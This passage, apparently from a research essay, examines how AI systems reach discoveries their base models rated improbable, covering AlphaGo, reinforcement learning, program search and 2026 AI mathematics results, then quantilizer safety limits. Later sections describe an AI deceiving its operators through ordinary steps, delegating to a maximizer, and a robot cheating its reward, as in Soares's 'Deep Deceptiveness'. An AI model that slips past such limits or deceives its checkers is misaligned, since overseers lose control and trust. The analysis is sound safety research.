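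This case supports Gowers's point that the line between examples and theorems is blurred. An algorithm sounds like an example in his sense, since the aim is to produce an object with a certain property. But in 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had already published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any possible one of this type, up to a constant factor, though they couldn't say how fast that was. If any such algorithm runs in linear time, theirs does too, so in a sense people had the object for 24 years and lacked only the proof that it worked.

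Other results broke the August pattern more clearly. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs show that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent* of an n-by-n grid of numbers with a number of operations that grows only as a power of n. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, so for a two-by-two grid it is ad + bc instead of ad − bc. A day later OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least about n^(9/4) operations, which matches a method it had published in October. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a lower limit of this kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

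All of these are claims about every possible circuit or algorithm, so no search through examples could settle them. Even in October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among 372 results by an OpenAI model. Gowers had acknowledged that models could prove general theorems too, but his observation that their most famous results were examples stopped being true within three months.

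The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP also look like a multiple discovery. They give different lower bounds on circuit size, which suggests that the arguments differ. If the companies worked independently, the result was probably well within reach of the best systems by that week. But the usual worry that one side had a hint from the other is more serious here than it was for Newton and Leibniz, because a company whose system needs only hours or days to find a proof could start after hearing a rumour and still finish at almost the same time.

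An AI proof can look unnatural even to an expert on the problem. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October using a new recursive code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her calling the code "some alien craziness". She thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. If there is one, the model took an unnatural path when a natural one existed, and its proof would be a poor guide to how surprising the discovery had to be. But she was writing on the day the proof appeared, and the code may seem less alien after a year of working with it.

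For these proofs, unlike the cap-set proof or Einstein's notebooks, anyone with access to the model and its logs could restart the model many times just before a decisive step and count how often it takes that step again.

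## AI systems that find what their base models rated improbable

A modern AI model calculates a probability for each possible next step. When a model contributes to a discovery, researchers can therefore look up how improbable a step was under its base distribution, or run the model many times and count its successes. They have done this with a board game, mathematics problems and computer programs.

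### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players almost never played at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

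AlphaGo could estimate such chances because it contained a *policy network*, which DeepMind had trained to predict the next move in games between strong human players. If AlphaGo had chosen moves at random in proportion to these probabilities, it would almost never have played move 37. But it used them mainly to decide which moves to examine first. A second network, the *value network*, estimated who was winning in any position, and a tree search used both networks to simulate how the game might continue.

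At each position in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those simulations that tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried.

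Suppose results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c is 5. One move has a P of 50% and an average result of 0.1. Another has a P of 1 in 10,000, and the search counts its result as 0 until it has tried it. At first the search always picks the likely move. After about 50,000 simulations, the likely move's bonus has shrunk to 0.01, while the untried move's bonus has grown to 0.11, so the search tries it. If the result is 0.3, the search will keep coming back to it. AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most often, so it can end up playing the unlikely one.

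A low probability therefore can delay a move for a very long time but doesn't exclude it. In this example, a move 100 times less likely would take 10,000 times as long to be tried, and a move with a probability of zero would never be tried.

Move 37 was an improbable step under the base distribution, and no series of more probable moves on the board would have replaced it. But AlphaGo didn't need an unusual idea to consider it, because a Go board has only 361 points. The program could list every legal move, and simulating games took very little compute.

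Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google. Moves with such a low rating may be fairly common as a group. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human will play one of them 2% of the time. Brilliant moves with such a low rating are much rarer.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It began with random play, used tree search to find better moves than its network suggested, and trained the network to predict those moves, so the next search started from an improved network. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. As in the maize experiment, selection had changed the odds, so a move that initially took a long search to find might later be the network's first suggestion.

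### Success in many attempts

A language model can't list every possible proof as AlphaGo could list every move, so researchers draw samples from it instead. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a solution as improbable as move 37, with p = 0.0001, this gives:

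| Number of samples (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Ten thousand samples that contain one success on average may still contain none. Pass@k also counts a success even if nobody could tell it from the failures. A chemist with 10,000 proposed molecules, one of which works, still has to find the one that does.

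Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, and which model scores best can depend on k. Suppose model A solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while model B solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, A averages 5% and B averages 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, A averages 99% and B averages 50%.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

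Many developers improve language models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably, an effect they call sharpening.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead when each model had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the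 success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

High values of k can exaggerate a model's ability because some correct answers are lucky guesses. The answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once.

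Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On school-level word problems, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, leaving out one unclear case, the base model did so for 5 of 6 questions and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck thus explains only a few of the successes, though the AIME check was very small. The programming results support this conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

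They also had both versions of one model answer two AIME problems 16 times each. The base model rated the trained model's answers about as probable, token by token, as its own more typical ones. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model beat its base model at every k they tried, which suggests that it had learned approaches from the stronger model.

Penalizing KL divergence from the base model is a poor way to preserve rare solutions. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind, success on the first attempt hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower. If a base model finds a solution 1% of the time and the trained model never does, that loss alone can add as little as 0.015 bits to the divergence.

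In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked which correct solutions a model kept, gained and lost during training. They found that training can make a model more reliable at finding some solutions it could already reach, while removing its access to others. Some trained models became less certain about the next token on average, so their individual steps varied more, yet they gave a narrower range of final answers.

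Limited sampling may explain the losses. Suppose a model's usual approach to a problem is wrong, and it tries the right one once in 100 attempts. If training samples eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that none will use the right approach, leaving no correct attempt to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) shows, in an idealised model with two approaches, that training can commit to the wrong one before the right one has appeared. It predicts that the losses will be concentrated among problems the base model solves only occasionally.

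### Evidence for new abilities

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that other studies had stopped training too early. Their method, ProRL, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, science and programming. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt. ProRL also penalised KL divergence, but it periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. The model could therefore stay fairly close to its previous version at each stage and still end up far from the base model.

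*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, including some on a benchmark outside the training data. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, so the overall pass@256 concealed the gains. However, 256 failures don't show that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

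The same ambiguity affects evidence for sharpening. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. On school-level word problems, the share it solved rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% when any of 256 attempts could succeed. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned to put its best reasoning first. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage. The rise at 256 attempts differs from the decline Yue and colleagues found, but it needn't involve a new ability either. If the chance of solving a problem on one attempt rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%.

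Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these difficulties by inventing the skills themselves. They taught a model a set of text-rearranging functions with meaningless names, so it couldn't have seen them before. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had trained on. Neither training on single functions nor training the model to imitate correct solutions to the combined problems produced this ability.

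*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length, so improving the reliability of each existing skill can make long solutions achievable.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 315 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

Raising the chance of getting each step right from 60% to 90% makes each step only 1.5 times as likely, but it makes a 20-step solution more than 3,300 times as likely. At 60%, even 256 attempts would find the solution less than 1% of the time, so a researcher would probably record it as impossible for the base model. The trained model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it had only become better at steps it already usually got right.

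Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "new" means. Nearly all these experiments used small models and at most about 1,000 attempts, so they provide little evidence about what much larger training runs can add.

### Drawing more from an untrained model

If training mostly sharpens a model, a better way of sampling should achieve something similar without training. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tested this at Harvard in 2025 by raising the probability of each complete answer to a fixed power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of 4, answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%.

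They applied the power to complete answers, which matters because favouring the most probable next step can lead away from the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. It starts with word B 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Raising only the first word's probabilities to the fourth power makes the model start with A 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power makes it choose B more than 99% of the time.

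Nobody can calculate the new probabilities directly, because there are too many possible answers. Karan and Du's program instead repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the whole answer is. With one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate on a set of competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a set of programming tasks, the rate rose from 32.9% to 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

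This is strong evidence that much of what training adds was already probable enough in the base model to find. But the method favours answers that are likely under the base model, so it would usually make a correct but very unlikely answer even rarer.

### Programs that evolve

Sampling alone gets no nearer to a solution as it goes on, since attempt 10,000 has the same chance as attempt 1. Program search adds retention. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applied it to the cap-set problem, which asks how many Set cards one can choose without any three forming a set. A person wrote a program that builds a collection one card at a time, leaving out the function that decides which card to try next. FunSearch then repeated four steps:

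1. **Propose.** It gives a language model two of the better functions found so far and asks for an improved version.
2. **Score.** It runs the new function and counts how many cards the resulting collection contains.
3. **Keep.** It stores functions that work, discards those that crash or break the rules, and gives higher-scoring ones a better chance of serving as examples.
4. **Propose again.** It chooses new examples from the enlarged store and returns to the model.

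To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch kept several separate populations and regularly replaced the worst half of them with copies of good functions from the others.

For the game with eight features and 6,561 cards, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, where the previous record was 496. This took about a million samples, and most runs didn't reach 512. The language model didn't change during the search. It only had to write short variations on functions in its prompt, and most of these variations were useless. The result is a fairly clear example of combining many ordinary proposals with feedback and retention, although nobody measured how often the model would have written the winning function from scratch.

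AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used stronger models than FunSearch and could edit whole programs instead of one short function. It needed thousands of samples rather than millions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

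Its developers also tested the system without retention, giving the model the same starting program every time. It did considerably worse on both tasks they tried, so the results didn't come just from drawing many samples from a good model.

Both systems depend on a score that rises with partial success. A cap set of 500 cards is better than one of 496, even if neither is the largest possible. A failed proof usually has no such score, which may be why the early successes of program search were mostly constructions and faster algorithms. This fits Gowers's later observation that language models did best where they could try many ideas.

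In early 2026 researchers went further with TTT-Discover, which updates the model itself while it works on a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model generates 512 attempts, and the system scores them and trains the model on the results. Since one excellent solution is enough, the training gives extra weight to the best attempts instead of maximizing the average score. The system uses a rule similar to AlphaGo's to choose which earlier solutions to build on.

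One of its tests was Paul Erdős's problem of splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups. For each possible difference, one counts the pairs, with one number from each group, that differ by that amount. The aim is to choose a split that keeps the largest count as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had shown that for large n this count need not exceed about 0.380924 times n. TTT-Discover, using an openly available model, lowered the bound very slightly, to 0.380876.

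FunSearch kept good programs. TTT-Discover keeps them too, and also updates the model to make the kinds of change that led to them more probable. A proposal that the original model would almost never have made can become likely by the fortieth round.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

By October 2026 a model could solve many research problems without an elaborate search around it. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Two results, one about the zeta function and one about the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure.

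Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Ninety of the problems were on an AI-compiled list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

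About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code doesn't always cover the main result. For about 38 of 290 theorems, it doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the same post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries.

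The model produced results on 372 of 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, or a surprisal of 3.4 bits for an average problem. That would be the chance of success per run if OpenAI ran the model once on each problem. But a paper can come from a single prompt even if ten earlier runs on the same problem failed. If every problem had ten independent runs and the same chance of success, 9% overall would mean only about 1% per run. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had not explained the procedure or the training, or disclosed how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 problems addresses only part of this objection.

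A run lasting several hours is also a search. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens. In that much text, a model can try an approach, find a mistake, keep a useful lemma and start again. A 9% chance of success per run therefore doesn't mean the model had a 9% chance of thinking of the solution immediately.

### How far the base distribution has moved

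Leech and colleagues recall that five years before this release, all AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. Nobody measured how likely those systems were to solve a major open problem. Suppose the chance was one in a billion for a problem that the 2026 model solves once in ten runs. The surprisal would then have fallen from about 30 bits to 3.3. Finding the solution would take about a billion samples with the older model and about ten with the newer one.

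A breakthrough for mathematicians can thus be a fairly ordinary output for a current model. Much of the search has moved into training, where developers reward models for reasoning successfully on huge numbers of other problems. The cost per result was already low two months earlier, in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of the tokens needed to find ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

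Harder problems could still require a large search. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September with the same model it used for the October release, but with 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Such a large effort would have been unnecessary if a single agent had a good chance of finding the proof in a few hours. The size of the effort doesn't show whether the agents found one very improbable idea or combined many ordinary ones.

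The October proofs probably include both kinds. The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros of the zeta function with a real part above 7/8, describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. This fits the experts' view that the paper combines known ideas. But its result was one of the two outside the standard procedure and may have taken far more than three hours.

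The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with the code that Moshkovitz found alien, is the best candidate for a step that people would almost never have taken. But the paper was not among the exceptions, so it apparently came from an ordinary run. A construction that astonished a specialist may therefore have been reasonably probable for the model.

Expert opinion can also make the right direction look improbable. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it can, though Aaronson says most researchers expected the opposite. Someone who shared that expectation would have spent most of her time trying to prove that no such table exists. A model that tried both directions equally often would have needed no unusual insight to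 start on the right one.

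## What happens when a mild optimizer chooses each step

A mild optimizer could choose one step at a time, as program search does, instead of drawing a complete research plan from its base distribution. It could then find much rarer results, but its guarantee against hidden harm would weaken by an amount that depends on how the harm arises.

### Whole plans and single steps

Suppose a trusted researcher produces plans of T steps, and D(plan) is the probability that she produces a particular one. A whole-plan quantilizer ranks complete plans and picks from the top fraction q, so for every plan

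Q(plan) ≤ D(plan)/q.

A stepwise quantilizer ranks the possible next steps each time and picks from the top fraction q of those. Its density ratio is at most 1/q at every step. These ratios multiply over the plan, which gives

Q(plan) ≤ D(plan)/q^T.

With q = 0.1 and T = 10, the density ratio of a plan is at most 10 for the whole-plan quantilizer and at most 10 billion for the stepwise quantilizer. Suppose a discovery needs ten steps, the researcher takes each with a probability of 10%, and the system always ranks the right step first. The researcher completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. The whole-plan quantilizer completes it at most once in a billion attempts, and the stepwise quantilizer completes it every time.

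The stepwise quantilizer could keep the ratio for the whole plan down to 10 if it used a q of about 0.79, discarding only the worst fifth of the options at each step. It would then make the discovery once in a billion attempts, just like the whole-plan quantilizer.

The difference in power can also be expressed in bits. On average, one in every 2^n random draws from the base distribution falls in the top 1/2^n, and n bits are enough to identify that draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/2^n is therefore roughly as capable as a perfect optimizer that has only n bits to specify its plan. Quantilizing a whole plan with q = 0.1 provides 3.3 bits, and quantilizing each of ten steps with the same q provides 33.

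The stepwise system also has to rank unfinished plans, whereas the whole-plan system only has to evaluate finished ones. Without useful intermediate feedback, the stepwise system moves away from its base distribution at every step, possibly with no benefit.

### When hidden costs multiply

A density ratio of ten billion doesn't always mean ten billion times as much harm. Suppose an operator controls a mining robot for ten hours. Each hour there is a 10% chance that she sends it one level deeper, and otherwise she leaves it where it is. The system's value estimate is higher for going deeper, so a stepwise quantilizer with q = 0.1 goes deeper every hour. The table compares three kinds of damage that the value estimate might leave out.

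| Hidden damage | Operator's expected damage | Stepwise quantilizer's expected damage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 each time a robot goes deeper, with each hour's choice at a different, unconnected mine | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10 times |
| $1,000 for every hour that ends three or more levels down | $216 | $8,000 | 37 times |
| $10 billion if the robot is ten levels down after ten hours | $1 | $10 billion | 10 billion times |

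At the unconnected mines, no choice affects any later situation, and the total damage is the sum of the damage from each choice. The quantilizer's expected damage from each choice is at most 1/q times the operator's, so its expected total damage is also at most 1/q times the operator's. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, analysed this independent case.

In the second row, the damage still adds up hour by hour, but earlier choices determine how deep the robot is later. The operator rarely gets three levels down, but the quantilizer is there from the third hour on. Each unusual choice needed to reach a damaging situation can contribute another factor of up to 1/q.

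In the last row, the damage depends on the whole pattern of choices. The operator goes one level deeper fairly often, but almost never ten times in a row. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.1 would keep the expected damage within ten times the operator's in all three rows.

But whole-plan quantilizing achieves little when there are many independent decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because they spread a limited gain over all the rounds. Suppose a system makes 100 independent decisions, and the estimated values of the options follow a bell curve. Choosing each option from the top tenth improves each decision by about 1.75 standard deviations on average, while choosing the whole series from the top tenth of series improves each by only about 0.18. If costs are independent and additive, both methods keep the expected cost within ten times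 the base level, so the stepwise method is clearly better.

### Limiting the time spent in each situation

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to cases like the one in the second row, where choices change later situations. She considers a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system in some state takes an action and moves to a new state with known probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, which is never negative.

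Kosoy's method limits how much more time the system spends in any state than a trusted policy would. Z(s) is the share of time that the system's policy spends in state s, Z₀(s) is the trusted policy's share, and R is the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states. For any hidden penalty P(s),

Z(s) × P(s) ≤ R × Z₀(s) × P(s).

Adding this up over all states shows that the system's expected penalty is at most R times the trusted policy's. Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it maximizes

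average reward − η × R,

where η is a number that sets how heavily to count possible hidden penalties.

The robot that always goes deeper spends its tenth hour ten levels down. The operator's robot is at that depth in that hour only once in ten billion runs, so R is ten billion. A quantilal policy would go that deep so reliably only if η were extremely small. Kosoy proved that a computer can find quantilal policies efficiently when it knows the rules of the environment. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose some of its actions at random.

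The guarantee covers only penalties that depend on the current state. If the harm depends on the order of earlier actions, each state has to include the whole history. The number of states then grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the method in effect limits complete trajectories.

Kosoy's limit, like the quantilizer's guarantee, applies to discoveries as well as disasters. If a trusted mathematician spends almost no time in the state of having a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a policy with a small R can't spend much time in that state either.

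### The growth of KL divergence

KL divergence adds up over steps because the logarithm of a plan's density ratio is the sum of the logarithms for its steps. Taking the average gives

KL(whole plan) = sum of the average KL at each step.

A stepwise quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of up to 3.3 bits per step, or 33 bits over ten steps.

Language-model developers often use a similar method called *best-of-n sampling*, in which a system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers commonly calculated its KL divergence as

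ln n − (n − 1)/n,

where ln is the natural logarithm and each unit equals about 1.44 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, choosing the better of many draws can at most double that output's probability. The true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, or 0.69 units, but the formula gives 5.9 units for n = 1,000. It is much more accurate when every output is so improbable that the same one rarely comes up twice.

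In the *blockwise* version, the system draws n candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues proved that

KL ≤ average number of blocks × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The proof uses the chain rule to separate the first block from the rest. The divergence of the first block is at most the amount in brackets, and the same argument applies to each later block. The result holds however the system scores the candidates.

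Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) used this theorem in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* to estimate how far their blockwise method moves a model. They generated answers with a small version of Google's Gemma 2 and scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each block, the system gave more weight to whichever of the two was doing worse. The table shows the upper limits on KL divergence and the lower of the two scores.

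| Candidates per block | KL limit, 16-token blocks | Score, 16-token blocks | KL limit, 256-token blocks | Score, 256-token blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.13 | 1.94 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 0.80 |

With 16 candidates, each block can add at most 1.84 nats, so about 15 short blocks can reach the limit of 27.73 nats (40 bits). Each choice is modest, but together they could move the model far from its starting point.

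Short blocks save a lot of computation. Choosing among four candidates for each short block scored better than choosing among 16 for each long one. But when the KL limits were about equal, at 2.87 and 3.02, the long blocks scored higher, 0.80 compared with 0.68. The comparison is rough because the true divergences may be well below the limits.

Moving further from the base model doesn't guarantee a better result either. Son and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, with equal weight on both scores. Its estimated divergence was 336, but it scored only 0.78. In other tests, they tried blocks of 4 to 128 tokens, and their method's gains were largest with 16 or 32. They suggest that the quality of the final answer is hard to predict from a very short block.

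### Taylor's Sudoku example

The base distribution causes a different problem if a system can solve a task but can't follow the trusted person's reasoning. Taylor's example is a Sudoku puzzle that a human and an AI system can both solve, but by different methods. The system trains a model to imitate how the human fills in the grid. Because the system can't reason as she does, the imitation usually gets the puzzle wrong. Quantilizing over complete grids helps very little, because the correct grid has a tiny probability under the imitation.

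Taylor also considered softer limits based on *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable setting α. At α = 1 it equals the KL divergence, and as α increases, large density ratios count for more. As α approaches infinity, only the largest ratio matters, as it does for a quantilizer. If an optimizer raises one option's probability from one in a million to 1% and otherwise follows the base distribution, its divergence is 0.12 bits at α = 1, 6.7 bits at α = 2, and 13.3 bits in the limit.

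A system with one of the softer limits might solve the Sudoku, but it could do so by making some ways of filling the grid far more probable than a human would. Taylor suggested that the human and the system might have to adjust to each other. For instance, the human could demonstrate a method that the system can follow.

Choosing one square at a time makes the puzzle look much easier. Suppose 51 squares are empty and the imitation gets each one right 60% of the time, given that the earlier ones are right. It would then complete the grid about once in 200 billion attempts. A system that knows the solution can write the correct digit every time with a density ratio of only 1.67 per square. The imitation would probably have written each of these digits itself, even if the system found the solution through a search too large for any human to carry out.

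This could matter for a plan to build a factory or treat a disease, because the individual steps may look like ones a human would take even though no human has examined the reason for choosing them. It doesn't matter for Sudoku, since a wrong digit does no harm and anyone can check the finished grid.

### Moving the base distribution

Another approach keeps the optimizer mild but lets its base distribution improve. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raised this idea, and *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* sets it out in full. Developers first train a model on recordings and scores of people doing a task, such as playing the video game Breakout. They then ask the model for play that would score in the top 5% of games seen so far. They add the model's own games to the training data, so the scores improve and the target rises with them.

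This resembles the maize experiment, in which breeders repeatedly selected from a population that earlier selection had already changed. No round produces anything extraordinary by the standards of the previous round. But the density ratio relative to the original human data can grow by a factor of 20 each round, so a behaviour that people would show once in a billion games could become normal after seven rounds.

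*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* acknowledges that a model might eventually treat deception, or cheating to raise its score, as both normal and high-scoring. It offers several reasons for hope. A harmful new behaviour would at first be rare even if it scored well, so people might have time to notice it and give it a low score. Developers could also control how quickly the data changed, for instance by always taking half of it from humans.

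Keeping half the data human slows the change less than one might expect. If r is the largest density ratio between the current data and the human data, then after one more round it can reach

0.5 + 0.5 × r/0.05 = 0.5 + 10r.

The ratio can still grow about tenfold per round, so the one-in-a-billion behaviour could make up half of the data after nine rounds instead of seven. This growth would stop only if the model's own games made up less than 5% of the data. At 4%, the ratio would never exceed 4.8, but there would also be much less room for improvement.

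These figures assume that the behaviour always ranks near the top and that nobody intervenes. If people can recognise the behaviour early, a gradual change gives them several chances to stop it. But according to the same proposal, harmful and useful behaviour may differ only slightly, in which case the harmful kind could appear suddenly. The proposed test uses a simulated robot whose job is to water tomatoes. The robot could cheat by putting a bucket on its head so that every plant looks watered, and researchers could see whether this behaviour spreads slowly or all at once.

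It also suggests testing whether such models are less likely to discover tricks that need many simultaneous changes. If they are, the method would give some protection against harms that need such changes, but it would also miss discoveries that need them.

### Harms made of ordinary steps

If breakthroughs can consist of ordinary steps, disasters may too. For example, American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, but someone with drug money can deposit $9,000 at a time, and each deposit looks like a shop's takings. A rule about single deposits can't prevent this, so Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the reports.

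The same problem affects one of the arguments for quantilizers. A system with a modest goal might achieve it by building a powerful maximizer and handing over the work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation were improbable under its base distribution. But in an ordinary week, a programmer may install an optimization package, write a scoring function, connect it to live data and leave it running overnight. A system that chooses one step at a time could delegate in the same way without taking an improbable step.

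Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument in a 2023 essay, "Deep Deceptiveness". He imagines developers who train an AI to turn away from deceptive thoughts. The AI then works on a hard problem using general techniques, such as restating the problem in a different form. It eventually finds a plan that works by deceiving its operators, without ever having the kind of thought it was trained to avoid. Soares argues that deception is useful in some situations because of how the world is, so a capable problem solver can discover its benefits by many routes. His argument relies on a hypothetical story, not an experiment, but it shows why checking each thought separately might not be enough.

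Discoveries and disasters are not completely symmetrical, however, because a stepwise quantilizer makes a step more likely only if the step ranks highly. Suppose a disaster needs ten steps, each with a base probability of 10%. If these steps rank no higher or lower than others on average, each also makes up 10% of the top tenth, and the disaster remains a one-in-ten-billion event. If every step ranks at the top, each fills the whole top tenth, and the disaster becomes certain.

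So accidents unrelated to the system's goal don't necessarily become more likely. The greater danger is harm that helps the system score well, such as deceiving the people who check its work or taking resources that others need.

### A budget for the whole trajectory

One response is to limit the total departure instead of the departure at each step. The system keeps a running product of its density ratios, and once the product reaches a limit such as 10, it has to imitate the trusted source for the rest of the task. No complete trajectory is then more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the original guarantee applies again, even to harms that depend on the whole pattern.

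Such a budget lets the system concentrate its departures where they are most useful. Suppose a discovery needs ten steps, and the trusted researcher takes nine of them with 90% probability each and the difficult one with 10% probability. She makes the discovery in about 4% of attempts. A system that spends its whole budget on the difficult step succeeds in about 39% of attempts, compared with about 13% for one that must divide the budget equally over the ten steps.

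A budget of 10 raises the probability of a discovery from one in ten billion to only one in a billion, which is still out of reach. But the base probability can be much higher if the trajectory includes failed tries. If the researcher gets feedback and keeps her progress at every step, she will complete ten steps, each with a 10% chance of success per try, within 200 total tries more than 99% of the time. A system that merely imitated her could do the same, perhaps much faster, without using any of its budget. It would carry the ordinary risks of 200 tries without multiplying them.

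A budget for the whole trajectory therefore allows discoveries that a patient, competent researcher would probably make in time. It helps much less when a single step is very improbable. If the researcher would need a million tries at one step, a budget of 10 can reduce this to about 100,000 at best.

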